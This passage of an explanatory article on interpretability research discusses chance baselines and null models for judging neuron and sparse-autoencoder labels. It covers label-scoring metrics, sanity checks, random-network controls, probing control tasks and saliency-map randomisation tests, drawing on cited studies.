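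Labels for neural network units have the same problem, with concepts in place of sounds. Some concepts are common in ordinary text, so a label naming one of them will fit many passages by chance.

Suppose a researcher reads the five passages that activate a unit most strongly and accepts a label if it fits at least four of them. If 2% of all passages mention a bridge, five random passages would meet that standard for the label "bridges" less than one time in a million. If the researcher loosens the label to "bridges and related places", which fits 20% of passages, five random passages would do so about one time in 150. The looser label fits ten times as many passages but is more than 8,000 times as likely to be accepted by chance.

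The number of passages that fit a label means little until we know how common the concept is in the text as a whole. Finding that four out of five passages are about bridges is good evidence, but finding that four out of five contain a person's name may be no evidence at all.

### Rules that come from the data they are tested on

A permutation test corrects for a loose matching rule, because the rule also produces more matches in the shuffled lists. But it doesn't correct for a rule designed to fit the particular lists, which Baxter and Manaster Ramer warn against.

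In their own data, for example, the English words *dog* and *tongue* belong to the "t, d, th" class, and their Hindi counterparts both belong to the "k, g, ch, j" class. Someone who noticed this could add the combination to the rule and raise the score from nine to 11.

This particular trick would weaken the result. Both classes are common, so the new rule adds 7 × 8 = 56 possible pairs and raises the expected number of chance matches from 3.9 to 5.6. The p-value from the Poisson formula rises from 0.018 to 0.027. A cheat would do better to match English words that begin with "w" to Hindi words that begin with a vowel or "h". That combination also occurs twice, in *one* and *ek* and in *wind* and *havā*, but chance would produce it only 0.6 times on average. Adding it instead gives the same score of 11 and a p-value of 0.007. The evidence for a relationship now looks stronger, although nobody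 has learned anything new about either language.

The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat. When Ringe compared English with Turkish, he found six meanings where the English word begins with "b" and the Turkish word with "k", enough to pass his threshold. According to Welby and Whitman, one other correspondence passed. Ringe looked into the history of all eight word pairs and concluded that none were related. He warned that two significant correspondences should not count as evidence of a relationship without further investigation.

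Baxter and Manaster Ramer attribute the false positive to circularity, because Ringe's method looks for correspondences in a list and then judges their significance using the same list. The "b" and "k" pattern is presumably an accident of these 100 words and would disappear in a different sample. They suggest adding a correspondence to the match criterion only if enough examples from outside the list support it.

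A researcher who labels a unit can easily make Ringe's mistake. If five passages suggest the label "bridges", the label will fit those passages, so they can't be used to test it. The label has to predict the unit's activation on text that the researcher didn't use to choose the label.

### How to score a label

Even on fresh text, the score can favour bad labels. In 2023, OpenAI published an early automated system that used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 then used each label to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of ten passages, and the label's score was the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Five passages contained some of the neuron's strongest activations, and the other five were random.

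*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this system and 18 other methods all compare how strongly the unit fires on each input with how well each input fits the label. The methods differ mainly in how they turn these two lists of numbers into a score.

They illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires on pets. In a test set of six pictures, it fires on the two dogs and the cat but not on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the label. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

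| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" gets a perfect score on recall even though it is too broad, and "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores on precision even though they are too narrow. "Pet" scores higher than all the other labels only on IoU.

This matters because a very common way to check a label is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. That measures only recall, so a label as broad as "things" would score very well.

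### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two general tests that damage a correct label. The Missing Labels Test makes the label too narrow by randomly removing half of the inputs that fit it. The Extra Labels Test makes the label too broad by adding random inputs until twice as many fit. A sensible metric should give the damaged label a lower score. To pass, a metric's score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of units, both for real units in image and language models and for simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

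Of the 18 metrics they tried, only five clearly passed.

| Metric | What it measures | Labels it fails to penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely activation and fit rise and fall together | None |
| Cosine similarity | The angle between the two lists of numbers | None |
| F1 score | Precision and recall combined | None |
| IoU | Overlap, as in the pet example | None |
| AUPRC | Precision across all levels of recall | None |
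| Recall | Activating inputs that fit the label | Too broad |
| AUC | How well a score separates two groups | Too broad |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | Correlation, with half of the sample chosen for strong activation | Too broad |
| Precision | Fitting inputs that activate the unit | Too narrow |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation with and without the concept | Too narrow |
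| Accuracy | Inputs on which unit and label agree | Both |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation of ranks | Both |

Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to inputs with the concept and inputs without it, also failed to rule out labels that were too broad. Two of the remaining metrics were inconclusive.

Most of the failures happened because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit fires on one input in 1,000, and its label fits that input and one other. The label is twice as broad as it should be, but it still agrees with the unit on 99.9% of inputs, so accuracy barely changes. For units that fired on more than a tenth of the inputs, every metric except recall could detect a label that was too broad. SAE latents rarely fire that often, because they are trained to be active on few inputs.

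The correlation result is the most troubling one for automated labelling. Correlation easily passed both tests on a uniform random sample. But when half of the sample came from the strongest activations, as in OpenAI's system, the score fell for only about 60% of the real units whose labels had become too broad. Such a sample has very few inputs that fit the label but leave the unit inactive, and these are the inputs that show that a label is too broad.

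Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the metrics on units whose function they already knew, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, which each stand for one category. They checked whether each metric ranked the correct labels above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0, correlation averaged 0.88 and recall 0.67. Correlation computed on top and random inputs scored 0.66, and Spearman correlation only 0.09.

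They present the sanity checks as a minimum requirement. Even when a metric passes, we need to know what the wrong labels score to judge whether a particular score is high. An IoU of 0.2, for example, might be high for a rare concept but ordinary for a common one.

### What the 2023 labels got right

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made that comparison for OpenAI's labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The models are now old, but the design is still useful. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. Those 1,700 were the top 0.6% of the whole set.

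For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence, to test whether the neuron fired. A search of a large body of text also found places where the neuron did fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those fitted the label. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only half of what made the neurons fire. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

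The average F1 score was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired the same labels with random neurons, the average was zero. The labels therefore did much better than chance but were still too inaccurate to rely on, which a test against chance could not have shown.

OpenAI's scores had missed most of the errors. Huang and colleagues explain why with a neuron that fires on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, that will happen in about one test in 200. Among the 300 neurons, the original score had almost no correlation with the F1 score (−0.1), though this is partly to be expected because every neuron in the sample already had a high original score.

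More than 30% of the labels in the full set contained "related to" or similar wording, and many others were similarly vague. Huang and colleagues ask what "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers, since it could mean Italian food, pizza ingredients, or both. Someone who wants the label to be right can choose whichever reading fits the next passage, much as *maliq'a* can mean "neck" in one language and "drink" in another.

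The choice of units can also create leeway. In another test, Huang and colleagues trained a probe to predict the label from several neurons together. The F1 score rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons chosen for their similar labels, and from zero to 0.69 with 16 random neurons. Without the random neurons for comparison, a score of 0.69 would have looked like a success.

### Do 90% of neurons have one main job?

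The debate about neurons in late 2026 depends heavily on match criteria. Cammarata audited "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative therefore counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata estimates from these preliminary audits that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor jobs close to the main one. About 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are still unexplained.

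OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criterion have changed since then, so these two numbers don't show how much of the difference comes from the neurons.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one views as "one thing", for example whether closely related idioms in two languages belong together. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and these count as related. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata has good reason to connect these, having watched neurons develop during training. But someone who sees only the finished neuron and is free to invent the steps in between could connect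 almost anything.

An old example is the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now argues that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. This can be tested, because the neuron should then also respond to V shapes unrelated to cats or cars. A label such as "things that people like", which also covers cats and cars, would be much harder to test.

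In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues use a stricter approach on a different Qwen model. They trace which components make a neuron fire and which ones use its output, then group these patterns into "modes". Two sets of passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network handles them the same way. They also compare neurons with random directions, the kind of baseline an estimate like Cammarata's needs.

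Their descriptions let a judge model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire on a passage, but the comparison passages are random text. This makes the test fairly easy, which is also why OpenAI's scores were too high. If a neuron fires only on Colorado, even the label "American states" would separate its passages from most random ones. Passages about Utah and Nevada would be a harder test. They also ran a more demanding test, in which they switched a neuron off, replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description, and recovered 73% of the repairable damage. A label that is too broad should do worse on this test, because it would produce activations in the wrong places.

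Other researchers in the same debate have used different criteria. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By that standard the "John" neuron has one function, since it always adds "John", but it has at least two if judged by what makes it fire, because password cracking and the Gospels have little in common. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that a model needs on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 models, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. Despite the paper's title, this does not contradict the 90% estimate, because a model could need a fifth of its neurons at once even if each had a single function.

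Christopher Potts, who worked on the 2023 study with Huang, called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports. The essay does describe itself as a working hypothesis, and it gives no chance rate to compare with the 90%. One way to get one is to mix the real neurons with fake ones, each made of randomly picked passages, and have the same auditors judge them all without knowing which are which. If the auditors found one main job in 2% of the fakes, the 90% would be strong evidence that neurons are organised around single jobs, but if they found one in 60%, much of the 90% would reflect how easily people find a common theme.

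## Choosing what to randomise

To test a claim about a neural network, researchers can shuffle the labels, randomise the weights or use a partly trained copy. These null models rule out different explanations, so a finding can pass one test and fail another.

### Five null models

Suppose a probe can predict from a model's activations whether a film review is positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models that a researcher could compare the model with. Some treat the model's embeddings separately from its blocks. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model first assigns to a token, and the blocks are the layers that then process it.

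| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What disappears | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles the labels | The activations, and how common each label is | The link between each input and its label | The activations contain information about the concept |
| Randomises all the weights | The network's design, the tokenizer and the text | Everything the network learned | Training made the concept easier to read off |
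| Randomises the blocks only | The learned embeddings as well | Everything the blocks learned | The trained blocks add information, or preserve it better than random blocks do |
| Rotates the activations at random | The distances and angles between them | Any match between concepts and single neurons | The concept lines up with a neuron better than with an arbitrary direction |
| Uses a partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Everything learned later | Later training made the concept easier to read off |

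Shuffling the labels is the direct counterpart of the linguists' permutation test. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used it on probes that predict where a place is from a language model's activations. The paper compares the probe's error with the average error of ten probes trained on shuffled locations, and reports

1 − (error with real locations / error with shuffled locations).

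If the errors were 600 km and 1,000 km, the result would be 0.4. That would show the activations contain information about location, but a network with random weights might do nearly as well. Many places with "San" in their names are in the Americas, and a random network preserves that clue, just as it preserves the word "awful".

Comparing the trained network with random ones accounts for such clues. But if the trained network scores higher, the whole difference may come from its embeddings. Randomising only the blocks helps separate what the embeddings learned from what the blocks learned.

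Rotating the activations is useful for testing claims about individual neurons. In a layer with two neurons, a passage about bridges might give the activations (1, 0) and a passage about dogs (0, 1). Rotating these points by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron now responds to both passages, with opposite signs, and the second responds identically to both, so the label "bridges" no longer fits either neuron. But the two points are as far apart as before, so a probe that combines both neurons works just as well. Rotation is therefore a poor null model for an ordinary linear probe, which will score about the same on the real and rotated activations whatever the network has learned.

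Checkpoints help show when a model learned something. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trained probes for moral content, sentiment and syntax at successive checkpoints. Two sets of moral examples became readable about 4,000 training steps apart. For one of these sets to count as readable, the probe also had to beat a classifier by at least ten percentage points when that classifier saw only which words were present. Without that requirement, a probe might succeed early in training just because certain words predict the label.

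### How many random networks are enough?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the same test for all of these null models. The researcher makes B null versions of the network or data, runs the whole analysis on each one, and calculates the same test statistic every time, such as the probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

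Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why we need to add one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value. If the real network is no different from the B random ones, its result is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 results. It therefore comes first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give. This minimum is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

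In the English–Hindi test, the formula changes the p-value only from 11/1,000 = 0.011 to 12/1,001 = 0.012. It matters much more when no null result is as large as the real one. Without adding one to the numerator and denominator, the p-value would then be zero, which is significant at any threshold, even after any correction for the number of tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. Under the same conditions, about 25 of the 24,576 latents in the GPT-2 dictionary would get a p-value of zero.

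A single random network is not much use, because the smallest p-value it allows is 0.5. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in three language models and in one random copy of each. The trained models scored 0.80, 0.76 and 0.84, and their random copies scored 0.61, 0.60 and 0.68. One copy of each model isn't enough to measure how much the random scores vary, however convincing the gaps look.

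Random copies of the same model can vary quite a lot. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models of electrical brain recordings and found that two random copies differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most. On one task, five of the six trained models beat their random copies by 0.032 to 0.065. The smaller of these gains are about what we might see between two random copies. On sleep and emotion tasks, the random copy did at least as well as the trained model in half of the comparisons.

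More random copies are usually cheap, since nobody has to train them.

### Probes for sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks in each experiment. To score a probe, the researchers split the data into ten parts, trained the probe on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

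The first experiment used 1,000 film-review sentences. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive. They did the same for 100 copies of BERT with all the weights randomised. The probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. The later layers trended clearly upward relative to the random copies, so training may have had an effect that this experiment was too small to confirm.

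The second experiment, on 500 sentences, used probes that predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The probes were most accurate on BERT's middle layers, as in earlier research. Only those layers were significantly better than the random copies, and their margin over the copies was much smaller than their margin over a baseline that always guesses the most common answer.

The third experiment tested whether a small language model, Pythia-160m, represents where places are. The probe predicted latitude and longitude from the model's activations on place names. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks.

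The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which is far better than guessing. After passing through all the random blocks, the score fell to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that, by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores. (The p-value can still be no lower than 0.0099, because there were only 100 random networks.)

The paper concludes that the model eventually learns to encode space beyond what is in its embeddings. The comparison with random blocks doesn't establish this by itself, because random blocks make the information harder to read. Trained blocks that passed the embeddings along unchanged would score 0.45, the same as the embeddings, and would still beat the random blocks' 0.38. The final layers also have to beat the embeddings to show that the blocks added something.

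The 0.45 isn't evidence that the model learned nothing about places either, because training also shaped its embeddings. Some of the score may come from shared fragments such as "San", and a comparison with random embeddings would show how much.

### Information that a random network also contains

In the first experiment, probes on the trained BERT model did predict sentiment, but not detectably better than probes on random networks. This doesn't show that BERT has no information about sentiment. Likewise, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the layers that failed the second test lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

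Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue more generally, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, that a network can't add information about a sentence, because it calculates its activations from that sentence. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence itself does, as long as no two sentences produce the same activations. The same is true of a random network that gives every sentence different activations. In this strict sense, training can only make some of the information easier to extract.

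A better test would probe for a property that individual words don't reveal, such as grammatical role. "Love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". Its embedding is the same in both sentences, so the probe has to rely on context added by the blocks. Random blocks also mix in some context, but there is less reason to expect them to do so usefully.

### Control tasks

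A powerful probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model, using the 45 parts of speech in a standard set of labelled sentences. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always be an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its label.

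A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer, which lets it learn more complicated rules, got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its extra layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

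In another task, the probe had to find, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on grammatically. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The probe with the extra layer did slightly better on this arbitrary task than on the real one.

Control tasks can reveal a difference that a comparison with a random network misses. Hewitt and Liang also trained linear probes on an untrained version of ELMo that kept the trained word embeddings.

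| Activations | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate on the real task than a probe on the untrained network. But it scores lower on the random task, so individual words are harder to recognise from ELMo's activations. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must be relying on something else that ELMo learned.

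Pimentel and colleagues disagree with the preference for selective probes. A probe's only input is the activations, so they see no difference between learning the task and finding the information in the activations. They recommend the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one underestimates how much information the activations contain. They use the word alone as a baseline and measure how much more information the activations provide. For parts of speech, their estimates were higher for BERT than for the baseline in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations, they were higher for BERT in every language, but by at most 12%.

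Pimentel and colleagues are right that selectivity doesn't measure the amount of information. But by their own argument, training doesn't increase that amount, so to find out what a model learned, researchers have to ask how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction needs a more formal definition.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe got 74.48% on random parts of speech, about 20 points less than on the real ones, so it looked less selective than the alternatives. Other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. If it did, the probe should be able to learn the task from any activations. In practice it needs activations that identify the words, and some networks provide these more readily than others.

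*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls for choosing between probes. This equivalence doesn't make them interchangeable as tests of what a network has learned. ELMo's second layer shows that randomising the weights differs from randomising the activations, because a network with random weights still preserves word identity.

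Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a simpler version for a probe that predicts the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The probe was 88% accurate with real labels and 28% accurate with random ones. If each question gets its own random label, even a powerful probe can only guess the labels of new questions, so the low score is less reassuring than it seems. Hewitt and Liang's version is more demanding because the same words appear in both the training and test sentences, so a probe can score well by memorising their random labels.

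### Randomisation checks on saliency maps

Researchers compared trained and random networks before control tasks existed. A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to an image classifier. If the map highlights the bird in a photo of a bird, it may be showing what the classifier used, or just the most noticeable thing in the photo.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They randomised an image classifier's weights in 17 stages, working from the output back towards the input, and made a new map after each stage. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

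The simplest maps show the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's output. These maps and those from GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no trained network.

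Some methods multiply the gradient by the picture, and their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, the background pixels are zero, so they stay zero whatever we multiply them by, and the shape of the digit survives. The signs of the values did change, and when Adebayo and colleagues took them into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Whether the method passes therefore depends on the test statistic.

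Later studies found that whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. It trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape, so the correct object to highlight depended on what the network had learned. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test.

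*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two further problems with the randomisation test. The test gives higher scores to maps that change more, so a method that produces pure noise scores very well. It also gives low scores to some maps that correctly stay the same. If the lower layers of a network filter out the surface of a lake, randomising the upper layers won't make the lake affect the output, so a correct map should still not highlight it. Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient maps on a test of whether covering the highlighted areas affects the classifier's output.

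These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But a map that stays the same when every weight is random can hardly show what the network learned about that picture. Researchers still use the check on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. By Binder and colleagues' argument, this is encouraging but could also be a sign of noisy maps.

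### Which null model is fair?

Random weights can also be too weak a baseline. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) rejects them as the baseline for a gradient-based test because gradients in a random network are orders of magnitude larger than in the trained one. A difference between the two networks might then reflect only "the numerics of a broken network". The paper instead compares its result with random directions in the trained network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights may also make the network's output change less smoothly, and so make the gradients noisier.

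But random directions can also be too easy to beat. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested directions in a model's activations that were supposed to represent which multiple-choice option a cue pointed to. One null model used random directions with the same typical spread as the activations. The other used directions found by shuffling the options and repeating the whole search procedure. The second was stricter, because a direction fitted to data has an advantage over one picked at random, even when the labels are meaningless.

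Shuffling is not always the strict option, though. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested whether models trained on biological data represent which genes regulate each other. Its weakest null model shuffled the models' internal features across genes, which the paper compares to shuffling labels. A much stricter one shuffled labels only among pairs of genes that had similar numbers of connections and were active together to a similar degree. A model that had learned only which genes tend to be active together would beat the weakest null model but not the stricter one.

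*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did something similar with activations from models' written reasoning. Its probes predicted whether copying an activation into another run of the model would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes still did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

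In both cases the researchers identified a mundane explanation for their result and built a null model that preserved it. The same approach works for labels on units. If a unit labelled "bridges" might only be responding to long passages, the researcher can shuffle passages only among others of similar length. If it might be responding to the word "bridge", the null model should preserve that word, for example by swapping passages about bridges with passages about the card game bridge.

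Researchers who try several null models and report only the one that is easiest to beat can make a weak result look strong, as with Kessler's many measures of sound correspondence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting which null model was used. The gene study also compared its results with the highest threshold set by any of its null models. This removes the temptation to choose an easy one, but it makes real effects harder to detect, and the result still depends on which null models the researchers included.

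## Whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines

An SAE is itself a trained network, so researchers can randomise either the language model or the SAE. Randomising the language model tests whether a latent reflects anything the model learned, while randomising part of the SAE tests whether training the SAE captured anything a random dictionary would not.

### SAEs trained on random language models

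Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on three randomised versions of each model. The first version was the model before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, except that one of them kept the trained embeddings.

Another control tested a case where labelling ought to fail. It used the trained model but replaced a token's embedding with fresh random numbers each time the token occurred, so two occurrences of "bridge" had nothing in common.

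One language model wrote labels for 100 random latents from each SAE. To score a label, a model read passages and judged whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent. The score is the probability that this model ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, but their gap with the trained versions narrowed as model size increased. The label scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1b, an SAE with a dictionary 32 times smaller than usual reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its labels scored about the same.

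The control's low scores suggest that good labels depend on each token always entering the network as the same numbers. One latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on "trainers", whether the passage is about tennis lessons, patient simulators or Asics shoes. Another latent, from a version with random layers, fires on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov".

There is a simple mathematical reason why such latents survive many random layers. Suppose the activations are x = Dz, where z lists how active each feature of the text is (mostly zeros) and D contains the features' directions. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W gives

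Wx = (WD)z.

Multiplying changes the directions but not z, so the same features are active in the same places. Real layers do more than multiply, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks seemed to make their input even sparser. Their paper does not settle which effect matters more in language models.

One of their measures did separate trained from random models. They took the passages that activate a latent most strongly and calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

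H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t. A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers. In random models it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex from layer to layer.

In the trained model, some latents fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. In the random versions, label scores tended to fall as the variety of tokens grew. Entropy alone doesn't show whether a latent was learned, because the control also had high entropy, and a trained model also has low-entropy latents for single words, such as one for "Security" in the first layer of Pythia-6.9b.

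### What SAE researchers replied

An earlier version of the paper prompted a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, in which several commenters defended SAEs. One pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to label, because a model given the label "activates on this token" can easily predict where the latent will fire. Another was willing to bet that latents from random networks are much worse than those from real language models.

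Anthropic ran a similar test in 2023 on a random one-layer model. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the tokens alone would.

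These replies defend the latents well, but not the score. If "the word *trainers*" and a label for an abstract idea can both score 0.9, we can't tell from the score which of them depends on training. Heap and colleagues don't deny that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, so the two sides mostly agree.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found the same problem with GPT-2. Labels for SAE latents from a randomly initialised copy could score highly, even though those latents did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different random start.

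### Recovering 3,200 known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated each one as a feature. Each data point was the sum of about 20 features, each with a random strength. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and used about 20 at a time, matching the data.

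Each feature was compared with the latent closest to it in direction, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A similarity above 0.8 counted as a close match.

The four SAE designs tested differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for every input. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs, JumpReLU gives latents learned thresholds, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries.

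In the simpler setting, where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, with BatchTopK matching only three out of 3,200. Those designs still had an explained variance of about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

In the more realistic setting, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most common.

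The contrast between 71% and 7–9% is a little less damning than it looks. The logarithms of the features' probabilities were spread evenly over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common 8% account for about

1 − 10^(−0.08 × 4.3) ≈ 55%

of all feature activity. An SAE that found only those would have found the ones that matter most for reconstruction. That excuse doesn't work in the simpler setting, where every feature matters equally and TopK's success shows that an SAE can find them.

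The artificial space is also very crowded. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1 in its 100 dimensions, compared with ±0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The recovery rates may therefore differ for real models. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with more realistic correlations between features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. The average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on the number of active latents, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the other designs.

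### Freezing half of an SAE

An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active on a token and how strongly, and its decoder contains the direction each active latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with either the encoder or the decoder wholly or partly random.

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
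| Frozen decoder | The direction each latent adds | When each latent fires |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each direction, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | When each latent fires, and the rest of its direction |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern in the activations that each latent responds to | Its threshold for firing and the direction it adds |

They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. In the first, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 randomly chosen latents, then used each label to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. Half of the passages do, and the other half are random passages that don't. As with the neuron labels, using random passages makes the test easy.

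The second test was probing. For a concept such as French text, the researchers picked the latent whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept, then measured how well a probe could detect the concept from that latent alone.

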